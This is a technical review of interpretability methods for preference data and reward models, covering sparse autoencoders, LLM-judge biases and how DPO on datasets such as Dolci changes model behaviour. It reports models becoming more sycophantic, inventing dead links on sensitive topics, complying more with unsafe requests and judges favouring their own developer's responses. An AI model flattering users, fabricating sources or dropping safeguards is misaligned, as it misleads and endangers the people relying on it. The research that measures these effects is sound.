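Wedgwood and colleagues compared five ways of computing features. They used the pairs from their study of LLM judges, and each method produced 32 features. Three of the methods start from the difference between the two responses' embeddings:

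- **PCA on differences** uses the principal components of the differences.
- **SAE on differences** uses the same design as WIMHF.
- **SAE with selection** trains an SAE with 128 features, then uses Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, to choose the 32 that best predict a judge's verdicts.

The other two methods start from a small neural network trained to predict a judge's verdicts. For each response, the network receives the prompt embedding p, the response embedding r, and the product and absolute difference of each pair of corresponding numbers in p and r. It reduces these 6,144 numbers to 512, then 128, then 32, and then a single score. Wedgwood and colleagues apply either PCA or an SAE to the layer of 32 numbers.

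| Method | Features with a passing description | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUC, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE on differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SAE with selection | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PCA on the trained network | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| SAE on the trained network | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The ranges arise because the last three methods give different features for each judge.

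To test a description, Wedgwood and colleagues have GPT-5-mini decide which response it fits better in each of 100 pairs where the feature has a large positive or negative value. They then use a permutation test, which compares how strongly these answers are associated with the feature's values before and after randomly shuffling which answer goes with which value. The p-value is roughly the fraction of shuffles that give an association at least as strong as the original. A description passes if its p-value is below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction. This test is easier than WIMHF's fidelity test in one respect, because a description only has to work where the feature's values are large.

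Using large values for every method also removes the possible bias from tiny differences in Movva and colleagues' comparison with principal components. With large values, PCA still produced only 4 passing descriptions, while the SAE produced 18. The SAE's advantage in interpretability seems real, and its AUC is only 0.01–0.02 lower.

The trained network predicts verdicts much better. For GPT-5.1, its improvement over chance is 0.31, 138% more than the 0.13 of the best method without the network. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the relationship between embedding differences and verdicts must be strongly nonlinear. But the network may also do better because it receives the prompt as input, or because training determines which information it keeps from the full embeddings, while PCA keeps 32 directions without using the verdicts. A linear classifier on the full embeddings would help separate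 these explanations, but the published table doesn't include one.

The network's scores could also be too high. Applying PCA to a layer of 32 numbers and keeping all 32 components only rotates them, so the AUC of 0.81 is essentially the AUC of the network itself. The paper describes an 80/20 split for training the network and an 80/20 split for measuring AUC, but doesn't specify whether they are the same split. If they differ, the AUC was measured partly on pairs used to train the network.

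### How LLM judges differ from people

The three judges agreed with one another on about 82% of pairs, more often than they agreed with people. To look for the reasons, Wedgwood and colleagues used the 18 described features of the SAE on differences. All three judges preferred responses about concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, whereas people preferred flexibility and openness to uncertainty. Both people and judges tended to reject responses that emphasised growth and resilience over emotions and empathy, but the judges did so more strongly, with win-rate differences at least seven points more negative than people's. Claude was the only judge to disfavour responses that expressed a personal stance without disclaimers about being an AI.

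A difference in sign is better evidence of different tastes than a difference in size, because inconsistent choices pull win-rate differences towards zero. Claude, for example, chose the second response 61% of the time even though the order was random. This would happen if it chose the second response regardless of content in 22% of pairs, which would also shrink its win-rate differences by roughly a fifth. The other two judges chose the second response in only 52–53% of pairs.

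GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Wedgwood and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to how it judges responses to harmful requests. The corresponding feature was active in about a quarter of the pairs where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not. We would need to know how often the feature is active in other pairs to tell whether that is unusually high.

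On the Reddit questions about law, GPT-5.1 was more cautious than the users. Its win-rate difference was about 16 points higher for responses that focused on facts and formal procedures instead of self-help such as surveillance or lawsuits. On questions about academia, users preferred shorter, more informal comments and GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. Movva and colleagues also found that Reddit users like concise and informal comments. This agreement is some evidence against the suspicion that the Reddit labels were reversed, though the two studies use different sets of forums.

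### Inferences that people can edit

All these methods describe preferences after people or models have finished choosing. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead show people what a preference model is inferring from their choices and let them correct it.

Their method first draws pairs of options and has a language model write reasons for choosing each option. This step doesn't require data on what people chose. The model then condenses the reasons into a small set of dimensions, each with two named ends. For films, one dimension runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional". Finally, they find the direction in embedding space that matches each dimension, as they did with the privacy dimension for moral dilemmas.

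The preference model learns one weight per dimension. After each choice, the interface translates the three dimensions on which the options differ most into statements about what the person likes. In one version, people confirm or remove each statement. In the other, they adjust it on a five-level scale, from wanting to skip something to loving it. The method then finds the weights θ that minimise

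−Σ ln σ(s_t · u_t · θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

For choice t, u_t is the difference between the two options on each dimension, and s_t is 1 if the person picked the first option and −1 otherwise. The first term fits the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls the weights towards θ̄, which the method calculates from people's edits. The constants λ and μ set the strength of the last two terms.

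Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices, and the method used ten dimensions in each domain. The table shows, in percentage points, how much accuracy changed on choices left out of the fit.

| Change to the preference model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named directions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
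| Confirming or removing statements, added to named directions | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adjusting statements on five levels, added to named directions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Random directions are easy to beat, so the comparison with PCA matters more. With the same number of dimensions, the named directions were more accurate than PCA on moral dilemmas and about as accurate on films. People could therefore read the model's inferences without losing accuracy. The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

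The film results also show why people's approval isn't enough to validate an explanation. Confirming or removing statements didn't make predictions more accurate, yet people clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to chatbot responses but didn't test it with people. The 15 dimensions, which include conciseness, structure and actionability, captured only 6% of the variance in embedding differences, compared with 15–17% in the other domains. The 6% figure probably understates their value for preference pairs. The calculation compares options drawn at random from the whole collection, so it includes differences in topic, which mostly disappear when two responses answer the same prompt.

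### Discovering concepts and acting on them

*Position*, led by Kenny Peng and Movva, argues that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that researchers can't specify beforehand. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler methods often work better.

The paper cites two large evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, and found that they did no better than a model's ordinary activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that four simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting known concepts, and that prompting and fine-tuning beat them at making a model express those concepts. *Position* offers a simple explanation for the detection results: an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations.

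*Position* gives an example of discovery from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who studied a model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" became active before the model wrote the line ending in that word, which suggested that the model was planning ahead. Researchers would have struggled to choose that feature in advance. *Position* also reports that Movva's headline pipeline beat topic models, counts of short phrases and prompting a language model.

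The comparisons on preference data partly support this argument. Wedgwood and colleagues found that an SAE gave many more describable features than PCA, but predicted verdicts slightly less well than PCA and far less well than a trained network. WIMHF found specific preferences that ICAI missed. When Wojtowicz and colleagues already had a named dimension, fitting a direction to it worked well without an SAE.

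But ICAI also discovers concepts without an SAE, and 21 of its 50 principles added information to WIMHF's features. The evidence from preference data therefore supports using SAEs for discovery, but not relying on them alone. Movva was involved in both *Position* and the comparison with ICAI, which is another reason to want an independent test.

*Position* also acknowledges the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts. A developer worried about sycophancy already knows what to look for and could ask an LLM judge to label it or train a probe. Even when an SAE finds the concept, researchers can have a language model label the data for it and stop using the SAE's values. Movva and colleagues did this to compare concepts across datasets, but when they reversed labels on LMArena, they chose the pairs by the SAE's refusal feature. If they had also chosen pairs with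 an LLM judge or a probe, they could have tested whether the SAE is still useful once a concept has been identified.

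## Finding preferences that hold only in some contexts

A statement such as "refusals are preferred" can be true of two datasets that favor refusals for opposite kinds of prompts. Suppose that in each dataset, half of the prompts are dangerous requests, half are harmless, and every pair contains exactly one refusal. In dataset A, refusals win 90% of the pairs with dangerous requests and 20% of those with harmless ones. In dataset B, they win 30% and 80%. Refusals win 55% of all pairs in both datasets, but dataset A favors refusing dangerous requests and helping with harmless ones, while dataset B favors the reverse.

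WIMHF's regression gives each feature one coefficient for the whole dataset, so it can't show whether a preference holds only in some contexts. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues look for a concept and a context together, with hypotheses such as "when the prompt is an unsafe request, the labels favour refusals". The context is what the user asks in their prompt-conditioned pipeline, and what the two responses contain in their feature-conditioned pipeline. They ran both pipelines on the roughly 260,000 pairs in Dolci, using Llama-3.1-8B.

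### Summarising a pair with the model's own features

Bhalla and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Dolci's example responses, then trained a BatchTopK SAE on the activations of this SFT model. The SAE has about 65,000 features, with 128 active on each token on average. It learned from general text and chatbot conversations instead of the preference pairs, but it still reconstructs 83% of the variance in activations on Dolci. (The appendix gives these figures for layer 20. The main text mentions layer 24 and a different text mixture, so it isn't clear which SAE produced which result.)

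They use the model's own activations because they expect DPO mainly to strengthen or weaken concepts that the SFT model already represents.

An SAE of this kind gives 65,000 values for every token, so Bhalla and colleagues summarise each feature with two numbers for each prompt, chosen response and rejected response. The feature's maximum value shows whether it was strongly active anywhere in the text, and its frequency is the share of tokens on which it was active at all. Suppose a feature for emissions is active on 30 of the 150 tokens in the rejected answer about Rome and on none in the chosen one. Its frequencies are 0.20 and 0, so the difference, chosen minus rejected, is −0.20.

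Because large SAEs often split one concept across many features, Bhalla and colleagues test clusters of features instead of single ones.

The feature-conditioned pipeline clusters features using the texts that trained the SAE. It treats each feature as on or off in each sample and calculates the mutual information between every two features, which measures how much knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. This value is scaled so that 0 means the features are unrelated and 1 means either one determines the other. The pipeline then links the 1% of feature pairs with the highest values, finds densely linked groups, and drops those with fewer than four features, which leaves 814 clusters.

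Two features that never occur together are also informative about each other, but only slightly if both are rare. If two such features are each on in 1% of samples, their scaled score is about 0.002, so the clusters mostly group features that occur together. The method could put features for different parts of one range, such as low and high temperatures, in different clusters if those parts rarely come up in the same sample.

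### Starting from the prompt

The prompt-conditioned pipeline uses its own two sets of clusters. One groups features that tend to be active on the same prompts, such as requests for fiction on taboo subjects. The other groups features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together, such as several features for refusal phrases. To build them, Bhalla and colleagues drop features active in fewer than 200 pairs and response features that barely vary, then use a sample of 30,000 pairs to estimate how the rest vary together.

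Each pair then gets a score for each prompt cluster, such as the share of the cluster's features that are active on the prompt. It also gets a score for each response cluster m:

u_i,m = average over features g in cluster m of (D_i,g − μ_g) / σ_g.

D_i,g is the chosen-minus-rejected difference for feature g in pair i, and μ_g and σ_g are the mean and standard deviation of that difference across the dataset. Dividing by σ_g stops features with large values from dominating the average. A positive u means the chosen response exceeds the rejected one on this concept by more than usual in Dolci.

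For each prompt cluster k, Bhalla and colleagues select the pairs whose prompts express it most strongly, up to a fixed number, and calculate

Δ_k,m = (average u_i,m in the selected pairs) − (average u_i,m in all other pairs).

If cluster k contains features for unsafe requests and cluster m contains features for refusals, a positive Δ means the labels favour refusals more on unsafe requests than elsewhere. The same calculation with a cluster for harmless requests for advice could reveal that the labels favour unnecessary refusals. Δ would have opposite signs in datasets A and B.

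### Starting from the responses

The prompt-conditioned pipeline works well when someone already has a kind of prompt in mind. The feature-conditioned pipeline starts from a response concept and searches the dataset for places where the labels favour or oppose it. To define those places, Bhalla and colleagues group pairs by the concepts that appear in either response. For pair i and feature cluster m, they calculate

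s_i,m = sum over features g in cluster m of (c_i,g + r_i,g),

where c_i,g and r_i,g are the feature's frequencies in the chosen and rejected responses. Each pair now has 814 numbers. After setting aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity, Bhalla and colleagues rescale each list of numbers to the same length, so that only the mix of concepts matters, and sort the remaining 246,849 pairs into 512 groups. The smallest group has 28 pairs, the median group 401 and the largest 2,025.

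A separate score records which response shows the concept more. Bhalla and colleagues count a feature as present in a response if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens. Then

b_i,m = (features present only in the chosen response − features present only in the rejected response) / (features in cluster m).

Suppose a refusal cluster has ten features. If six are present only in the chosen response, one only in the rejected response, and the other three in both or neither, b is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. Dividing by the number of features makes clusters of different sizes comparable. The threshold for counting a feature as present excludes features that activate on only a word or two of a long answer. It is less strict with short answers, because a feature needs only one active token in a response of fewer than 100 tokens but 11 in a response of 1,000.

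Finally, Δ_k,m is the average of b_i,m inside group k minus its average in the other groups.

### Why the grouping ignores which response won

The plus sign in s_i,m prevents a circular result. Suppose we have 1,000 pairs in which one response refuses a dangerous request, the other complies, and a coin flip decides which is chosen. These labels contain no preference. If we grouped the pairs by chosen-minus-rejected differences, the pairs in which the refusal won would form one group and the pairs in which it lost would form another. A test would find a strong preference for refusals in the first group and against them in the second, but only because we had sorted the pairs by which response won.

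Swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves s_i,m unchanged, so all 1,000 pairs would look alike and fall into the same group. In that group, refusals would be chosen about half the time and b would average roughly zero. If the labels favoured one side, the average would move away from zero, and the grouping could not have caused that shift.

The prompt-conditioned pipeline avoids the problem more simply, because both responses share a prompt and the grouping uses only the prompt. Its response clusters come from chosen-minus-rejected differences, but the labels have little influence on them. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of every difference in it, so the product of any two differences stays the same, and whether two features vary together depends on these products. The labels do have a small effect through the averages that Bhalla and colleagues subtract.

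A symmetric grouping doesn't remove confounds. In about half of Dolci, a large model wrote the chosen responses. If that model adds links mainly when users ask for resources, both pipelines could show that the labels favour links in that context, even though nobody compared the answers.

### Comparing a group with the rest of the data

To judge whether Δ could be due to chance, Bhalla and colleagues use Welch's test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have equal spread:

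t = (mean inside − mean outside) / √(s_in²/n_in + s_out²/n_out).

Here s is the standard deviation in each set of pairs and n is the number of pairs in that set. Suppose the refusal score averages 0.12 in a group of 1,000 pairs about weapons and 0.04 in the other 9,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The gap is 0.08, the denominator is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/9,000) = 0.0167, and t is 4.8. If the group had only ten pairs, the denominator would be 0.158 and the same gap would give a t of about 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference.

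The gap is 0.16 standard deviations in both cases. Bhalla and colleagues report this effect size alongside the test because even a trivial gap can produce a large t-statistic in a very large group.

Subtracting the average outside the group removes any difference between chosen and rejected responses that is equally large everywhere. For example, chosen responses may be longer than rejected ones, which gives many unrelated features more chances to be present. A group of 1,000 pairs with an average of 0.04 would then have a t of 2.5 when compared with zero, even though the group is no different from the rest of the dataset.

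The subtraction also hides preferences that hold equally in all contexts. If the labels reward bold text equally in every group, Δ is near zero in each one, however strongly the model learns to use bold text. The sign of Δ can also mislead. Suppose a concept's score averages 0.05 inside a group and 0.20 outside it. Δ is −0.15, and Bhalla and colleagues would call the concept "rejected-leaning" in that group, even though chosen responses there still show the concept more often than rejected ones. Someone who wants to know whether Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests needs the average inside the group as well as Δ.

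Another concern is that combining 512 groups with 814 feature clusters gives 416,768 tests. Even if none of the effects were real, we would expect about 0.7 of these tests to reach a t of 4.8 in either direction. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would require a t of about 5.3, so even the clear result in the example would narrowly fail. Bhalla and colleagues' viewer hides clusters with fewer than ten features, so the real number of tests is lower. Still, they treat the results as a ranked list of candidates to inspect, not as established findings.

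### What the split-half check catches

Welch's test also assumes that pairs are independent, and Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that pairs from the same source or template are not. As a further check, they split the dataset into odd and even rows, calculate Δ in each half and keep a result only if Δ has the same sign in both.

Requiring an effect to have the same sign in both halves of the data is a weak filter. If the real effect is zero, each half is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the two agree half the time. With 416,768 effects of exactly zero, about 208,000 would pass. In the example with ten pairs inside the group, a real effect of that size would pass about 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% for a zero effect. With 1,000 pairs, it would almost always pass. Agreement in sign is therefore weak evidence of a real effect unless the effects in both halves are also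 large compared with the noise.

Bhalla and colleagues partly address this by ranking results by the smaller of the two halves' effects. That works well for the median group, which has about 200 pairs per half, but the smallest group has only about 14 per half. With a standard deviation of 0.5, noise alone would give that group effects of at least 0.25 with the same sign in both halves about 0.2% of the time. Across 814 feature clusters, that is one or two false results, which could rank above smaller but real effects from larger groups. The viewer's minimum size of 25 pairs doesn't help, because every group exceeds it. A higher minimum would help, as would a ranking that accounts for the standard error.

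Splitting the data by row number can't detect a problem that affects both halves. If 300 prompts come from one template, about 150 will land in each half, and a quirk of the template will appear to replicate. Keeping all prompts from one source in the same half would be a stricter test.

### Comparing predictions with what DPO changed

A stronger check is to train the model and see whether it changes as predicted. Bhalla and colleagues trained the SFT model with DPO on Dolci's pairs for one epoch. They then had both the SFT and DPO models respond to prompts from Dolci and measured how much each feature cluster had changed.

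Predicted and observed changes had an R² of 0.9 (a correlation of about 0.95) for the feature-conditioned pipeline and 0.58 (a correlation of about 0.76) for the prompt-conditioned pipeline. Bhalla and colleagues expected the weaker result because many prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, or around 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

The two values also seem to measure different things. In the published plots, each point behind the 0.9 is a response cluster, so that value covers changes across the dataset, such as more formatting. Each point behind the 0.58 combines a prompt cluster with a response cluster, so 0.58 is more relevant to preferences that hold only in some contexts. Predictions made before training are still useful at that level of accuracy.

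This comparison is better evidence than anything a regression on labels can provide, since DPO might have ignored many of the differences in the data. But it leaves several possibilities open:

- **The prompts came from the training data.** The model probably didn't memorise many responses in one pass, but the results don't show whether the changes carry over to new prompts.
- **The same SAE measured both sides.** Suppose a cluster labelled "refusals" really tracks short answers. If Dolci's chosen responses are longer, the cluster will be lower in chosen responses and will also fall after DPO. The prediction will succeed even if the model refuses as often as before.
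- **Some changes may follow from almost any preference data.** If DPO usually makes answers longer and more formatted, predictions from a different dataset might do nearly as well.

Bhalla and colleagues could test the last possibility by using another dataset's pairs to predict the changes, or by reversing Dolci's labels and checking whether the changes reverse too. They could address the second by having a judge without access to the SAE decide which responses fit each cluster's description. GPT-5-mini wrote these descriptions from examples, and Bhalla and colleagues checked them by browsing the clusters, a less rigorous check than WIMHF's fidelity test.

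An independent replication would be especially useful because Goodfire is building these techniques into Silico, its platform for designing models. Outside researchers could attempt one because Ai2, the institute behind Olmo 3, publishes Dolci along with intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations.

### Refusals fell for harmful and harmless requests

Some of the predictions can be tested without the SAE. Bhalla and colleagues used the feature-conditioned pipeline to find pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request, which suggested that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards. They tested this prediction on standard safety benchmarks, which include jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). They also tested three larger or differently trained models. The table shows each model after SFT and after DPO.

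| Model | Preference data | Safety score | Harmful responses | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolci | 0.849 → 0.758 | 15.7% → 21.7% | 88.8% → 98.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Dolci | 0.874 → 0.830 | 12.0% → 13.2% | 89.6% → 98.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Dolci | 0.904 → 0.815 | 9.0% → 14.3% | 90.0% → 100% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Tulu 3 | 0.911 → 0.775 | 7.4% → 19.7% | 88.4% → 97.6% |

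The safety score is an average over five benchmarks, and higher is safer. It fell for every model, as predicted. In one example, the SFT model refuses an unsafe request and redirects the user, while the DPO model largely complies and adds disclaimers.

But the last column shows that the models also became more willing to answer harmless requests. In Llama, failures to comply with these fell from 11.2% to 1.2%. DPO may therefore have taught the models to refuse less in general, rather than anything specific about unsafe requests. In Dolci, refusals might be the rejected response mainly on harmless prompts, and the models might have generalized from these to harmful ones. The pairs that reward unsafe compliance could also contribute, but the benchmarks alone can't show how much. Training without those pairs tests this more directly.

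The Tulu result also suggests that the problem isn't limited to Dolci. The Tulu model was trained on a different preference mixture and had the largest drop in safety score. Its data may contain similar pairs, or preference training may tend to reduce refusals whenever most prompts are harmless.

### Four narrower behaviours

The prompt-conditioned pipeline pointed to behaviours that a dataset-wide average would probably miss. Bhalla and colleagues wrote or collected 100 prompts for each of four such behaviours and compared Llama before and after DPO.

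| Behaviour | Measure | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy on physics questions | GPT-5.5's rating of how much the response praises the question | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Invented links on sensitive topics | Links that don't lead to a working page | 37 | 412 |
| Recognising benchmarks | Benchmarks named correctly from a description | 8% | 25% |
| Questionable fan fiction | Average of seven content ratings by GPT-5.5 | 3.26 | 3.87 |

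The ratings run from 1 to 7. All four measures rose, which supports the claim that the pipeline can find real effects of training. This result doesn't show how often the pipeline's hypotheses are right, because Bhalla and colleagues chose these as some of the most interesting and egregious cases. Testing a random sample of hypotheses from the ranked list would give a success rate.

These tests also cover only the context in which Bhalla and colleagues expected the change. To show that a preference is specific to that context, one would have to measure the same behaviour in others. For example, a text search finds links in 9,732 of Dolci's chosen responses (3.75%), and these responses are unlikely all to concern sensitive topics. After DPO, Llama might add links to answers about cooking or travel just as often. The hypothesis "adds links when asked about sensitive topics" would then be true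 but too narrow.

Bhalla and colleagues count the links that fail to open, and this number can rise because the model invents a larger share of its links or because it includes more of them. They chose the count because DPO sharply increased the number of links. More dead links are harmful either way for a user who asks for help with a sensitive problem. Some working links may also be counted as dead because their websites reject automated requests, though this would hardly explain an elevenfold increase.

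The benchmark result has a different complication. The underlying Dolci prompts describe a research idea and ask which of several datasets would suit it. In one published example, the rejected response is only "CelebA", the name of a dataset of faces, while the chosen response gives the same answer and explains why. The preference can't be for knowing the dataset, since both responses name it. It more likely reflects the explanation or which model wrote the response. Llama might have learned details about datasets from these explanations, but it might also have become more willing to guess. The increase from 8 to 25 correct answers out of 100 is too large to be chance, but either change could explain it.

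The fan fiction examples from Dolci are requests for crude comic stories about film and television characters. In this context too, the chosen responses comply and the rejected ones refuse. Whether that is a fault depends on the developer's policy, and someone worried about unnecessary refusals might welcome it. Bhalla and colleagues also found a substantially larger cluster of such stories in the SFT data, so DPO is probably strengthening a behavior the model had already learned.

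The physics prompts in the evaluation contain nonsense equations, and GPT-5.5 rates how much the response flatters the user. In one Dolci pair, a user complains that nobody explains what a photon is. The chosen response first tells the user that the frustration is justified, then promises a clear definition. The rejected response gives a short definition, then praises its own accuracy. A careful reader could prefer the chosen response for its physics despite the flattery. If so, the quality of the explanation is the confound, and the model learns to flatter as well as to explain.

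On a broader set of 15 sycophancy tests, Llama already scored high after SFT, and DPO made little difference. Blank and colleagues found a sharp rise after DPO on Dolci, but they measured only how often a different model, Olmo 3's 7B, abandons correct answers. Only one of the 15 tests, in which the user asks "are you sure?", closely resembles theirs, so a large change on that test could easily disappear in the average.

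## Reading concepts inside reward models and trained models

A model can learn something its training data don't seem to contain, as Olmo 3 did when preference training on Dolci made it more sycophantic. So researchers also look inside trained models to see which concepts they use. This is easiest with a reward model, because its last step is a weighted sum.

### How much one feature adds to the score

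A reward model turns its last activation h, a vector of several thousand numbers, into a score using one direction w and a constant b:

R = w · h + b.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library based on this equation. Suppose an SAE trained on these activations gives feature values f_i and decoder vectors d_i. Then

h = Σ f_i d_i + b_dec + e,

where e is the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Substituting this into the first equation gives

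R = Σ f_i (w · d_i) + w · b_dec + b + w · e.

Feature i therefore adds f_i (w · d_i) to the score. The dot product w · d_i doesn't depend on the text, so a researcher can calculate it once per feature and list the features that the model rewards or penalises most. The constants cancel when we compare two responses.

For the Rome pair, suppose the list feature has a value of 2.0 in the chosen answer and 0 in the rejected one, with w · d = 0.5, so it adds 1.0 to the gap between the scores. The emissions feature has a value of 1.5 in the rejected answer only, with w · d = −0.6, so it adds another 0.9. If the real gap is 2.4, the remaining 0.5 comes from other features and from e. Without the emissions penalty, the gap would be 1.5, and the predicted chance of the list being preferred would fall from 92% to 82%.

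### Where this calculation goes wrong

SAE training minimises the error over the whole activation, but the score depends on a single direction, so an SAE could reconstruct 95% of the variance and still miss most of what separates good scores from bad ones. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how reconstruction error affects the score of a reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs trained on the original Llama. Replacing the activations in one of the first ten layers with the SAE's reconstruction moved the score by about 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. An error of that size can matter when two responses have similar scores, though some of it may affect both and cancel. The reconstructions were much worse in later layers, which is a problem because the equation above applies only at the last layer.

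Many models also rescale the activation to a standard size before calculating the score. If the SAE is applied before this step, each feature's contribution to the score depends on all the others.

At earlier layers, w · d_i leaves out the effect of all later layers. A common approximation replaces w with the gradient of the score, which measures how the score responds to a small change in the activation at that layer. This approximation can still be wrong for large changes, such as removing a feature entirely.

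Nadaf tested how much later computation matters in two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using the models' own components (32 attention blocks and 32 MLP blocks) instead of SAE features. Nadaf calculated each component's direct contribution to the score, then swapped its output between the chosen and rejected responses and measured the change in score. The two measures ranked the components differently, with rank correlations from −0.45 to 0.13 over six tests, each on a single preference pair. Direct contributions were therefore a poor guide to causal effects in these tests.

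In one Skywork test, the last MLP had the largest direct contribution (5.6), but swapping the first MLP changed the score most (30.3). Nadaf attributes such results to redundancy, since other components can compensate for a late one. The first MLP also feeds every later layer, and its direct contribution doesn't include those effects. But the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on that kind of pair was only 6.4, so a change of 30.3 suggests that mixing early activations from two different texts disrupted the model. Swapping may therefore not be a reliable standard either.

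Nadaf also added six concept directions, such as agreement and verbosity, to Skywork's activations. The score rose linearly with the amount added, which Nadaf considers strong evidence that the concepts are linear. However, each slope is about 2.9 times the cosine similarity between the concept's direction and w, as expected if Nadaf added the directions at or near the last layer, where the score is linear in any added vector. The "confidence" and "hedging" directions both raised the score, although they should be near opposites, so the directions may share something unrelated to their names.

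Nadaf hasn't yet run the decomposition into SAE features and lists it as the next priority.

### An early study of a preference model

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024) studied a reward model with about 7 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF. Jannik Brinkmann trained SAEs with 32,000 features on six of its layers. Riggs took the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, used gradients to pick the 300 features that seemed to matter most, and then removed them one at a time to measure their actual effect.

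Features for "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses lowered the score, while features for "Thank you. No problem!" and for admitting that the user was right raised it. Riggs checked these features by writing short answers with and without each property, then removing the feature to see whether the difference in score disappeared. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and removing the feature took away part of the gain.

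The remaining differences were often large. Answers with invented web addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris, and removing the five strongest address features didn't eliminate the difference. For repeated text, Riggs reduced the difference more by also removing a feature for the punctuation that follows a repetition. Features for film titles and famous names seemed important, but Riggs couldn't change the score by editing text based on them.

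A commenter then counted phrases in HH-RLHF. In 1,139 pairs, only one of the two responses contained "https://", and that response was rejected 83% of the time. In 395 pairs, only one contained "I don't know", and it was rejected 58% of the time. The model had apparently learned general penalties from real but imperfect patterns. Llama, by contrast, produced far more links after DPO on Dolci's pairs.

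Another commenter asked whether SAEs work better than the simpler method of reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they share and testing the guess. Riggs replied that SAE features can expose accidental changes, such as a full stop that disappears when someone shortens an answer. This advantage is plausible, but the study didn't compare the two methods.

### Building a reward model from selected features

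*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to build a new reward model instead of explaining an existing one. It runs chosen and rejected responses through a language model and counts how often each SAE feature is active on the last token. It keeps the 128 features most over-represented in chosen responses and the 128 most over-represented in rejected ones. It then takes the dot product of the language model's activation with the decoder vector of each of these 256 features, and a small neural network turns the results into a score.

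This needs less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the usual reward models. The table shows accuracy with Gemma-2-9B for different inputs to the small network. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Input | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
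| Values of the SAE features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Full activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions come within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones. Selection does help, and on TruthfulQA it removes almost a third of the errors. But on safety preferences, directions chosen without looking at the labels reach 93.0%, so the selected directions' 94.4% does not by itself show that the method found the concepts behind those preferences. The activation evidently contains so much information about these labels that a few hundred numbers computed from it are usually enough to predict them.

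Liu, Li and colleagues' stronger evidence for the selected directions comes from using the reward model to filter new training data for a language model. After DPO on data filtered with these directions, the language model scored 79.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 78.7% when the filter used full activations. The selected directions also did better on the other two datasets, but by smaller margins. The researchers conclude that the SAE's directions work better on unfamiliar text. The improvement could also come from using 256 numbers instead of several thousand, and running the filter with random directions would help test this.

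### Suppressing formatting features

Sun and colleagues tried to make existing reward models less sensitive to formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, each with a plain version in the same words. For each SAE feature, they measured how much more active it was on the Markdown version. They ranked the features, favouring those with a large and consistent difference, and set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

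RM-Bench, their benchmark, has an easy split in which the correct answer is better formatted, a normal split with equal formatting, and a hard split in which the wrong answer is better formatted. These are averages over six Llama-based reward models:

| Split | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% |

This is roughly what should happen if the ten features track formatting. Damaging the models could also lower the easy score and raise a hard score that started below 50%. But it would hurt the normal split more, and it wouldn't lift one model's hard score from 53.7% to 61.0%. Much of the bias remains, since the edit shrank the gap between the easy and hard splits by only about 30%, from 42 points to 29.5. Setting ten random features in the same layers to zero would be a useful control.

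The features' automatic descriptions were less reliable than the selection. One feature responds to the asterisks that mark bold text, but its description is about sections that highlight key attributes. Another responds to emphasis markers, but its description mentions Python data structures. A researcher who searched the descriptions for "formatting" could have missed both.

The effect of a feature also depends on the reward model. Sun and colleagues selected the features on Skywork and suppressed them in the Tulu 3 reward model. Tulu 3's hard score rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its easy score fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and its normal score from 73.8% to 63.4%. The model did better when the correct answer was the plain one, but lost some ability to judge content.

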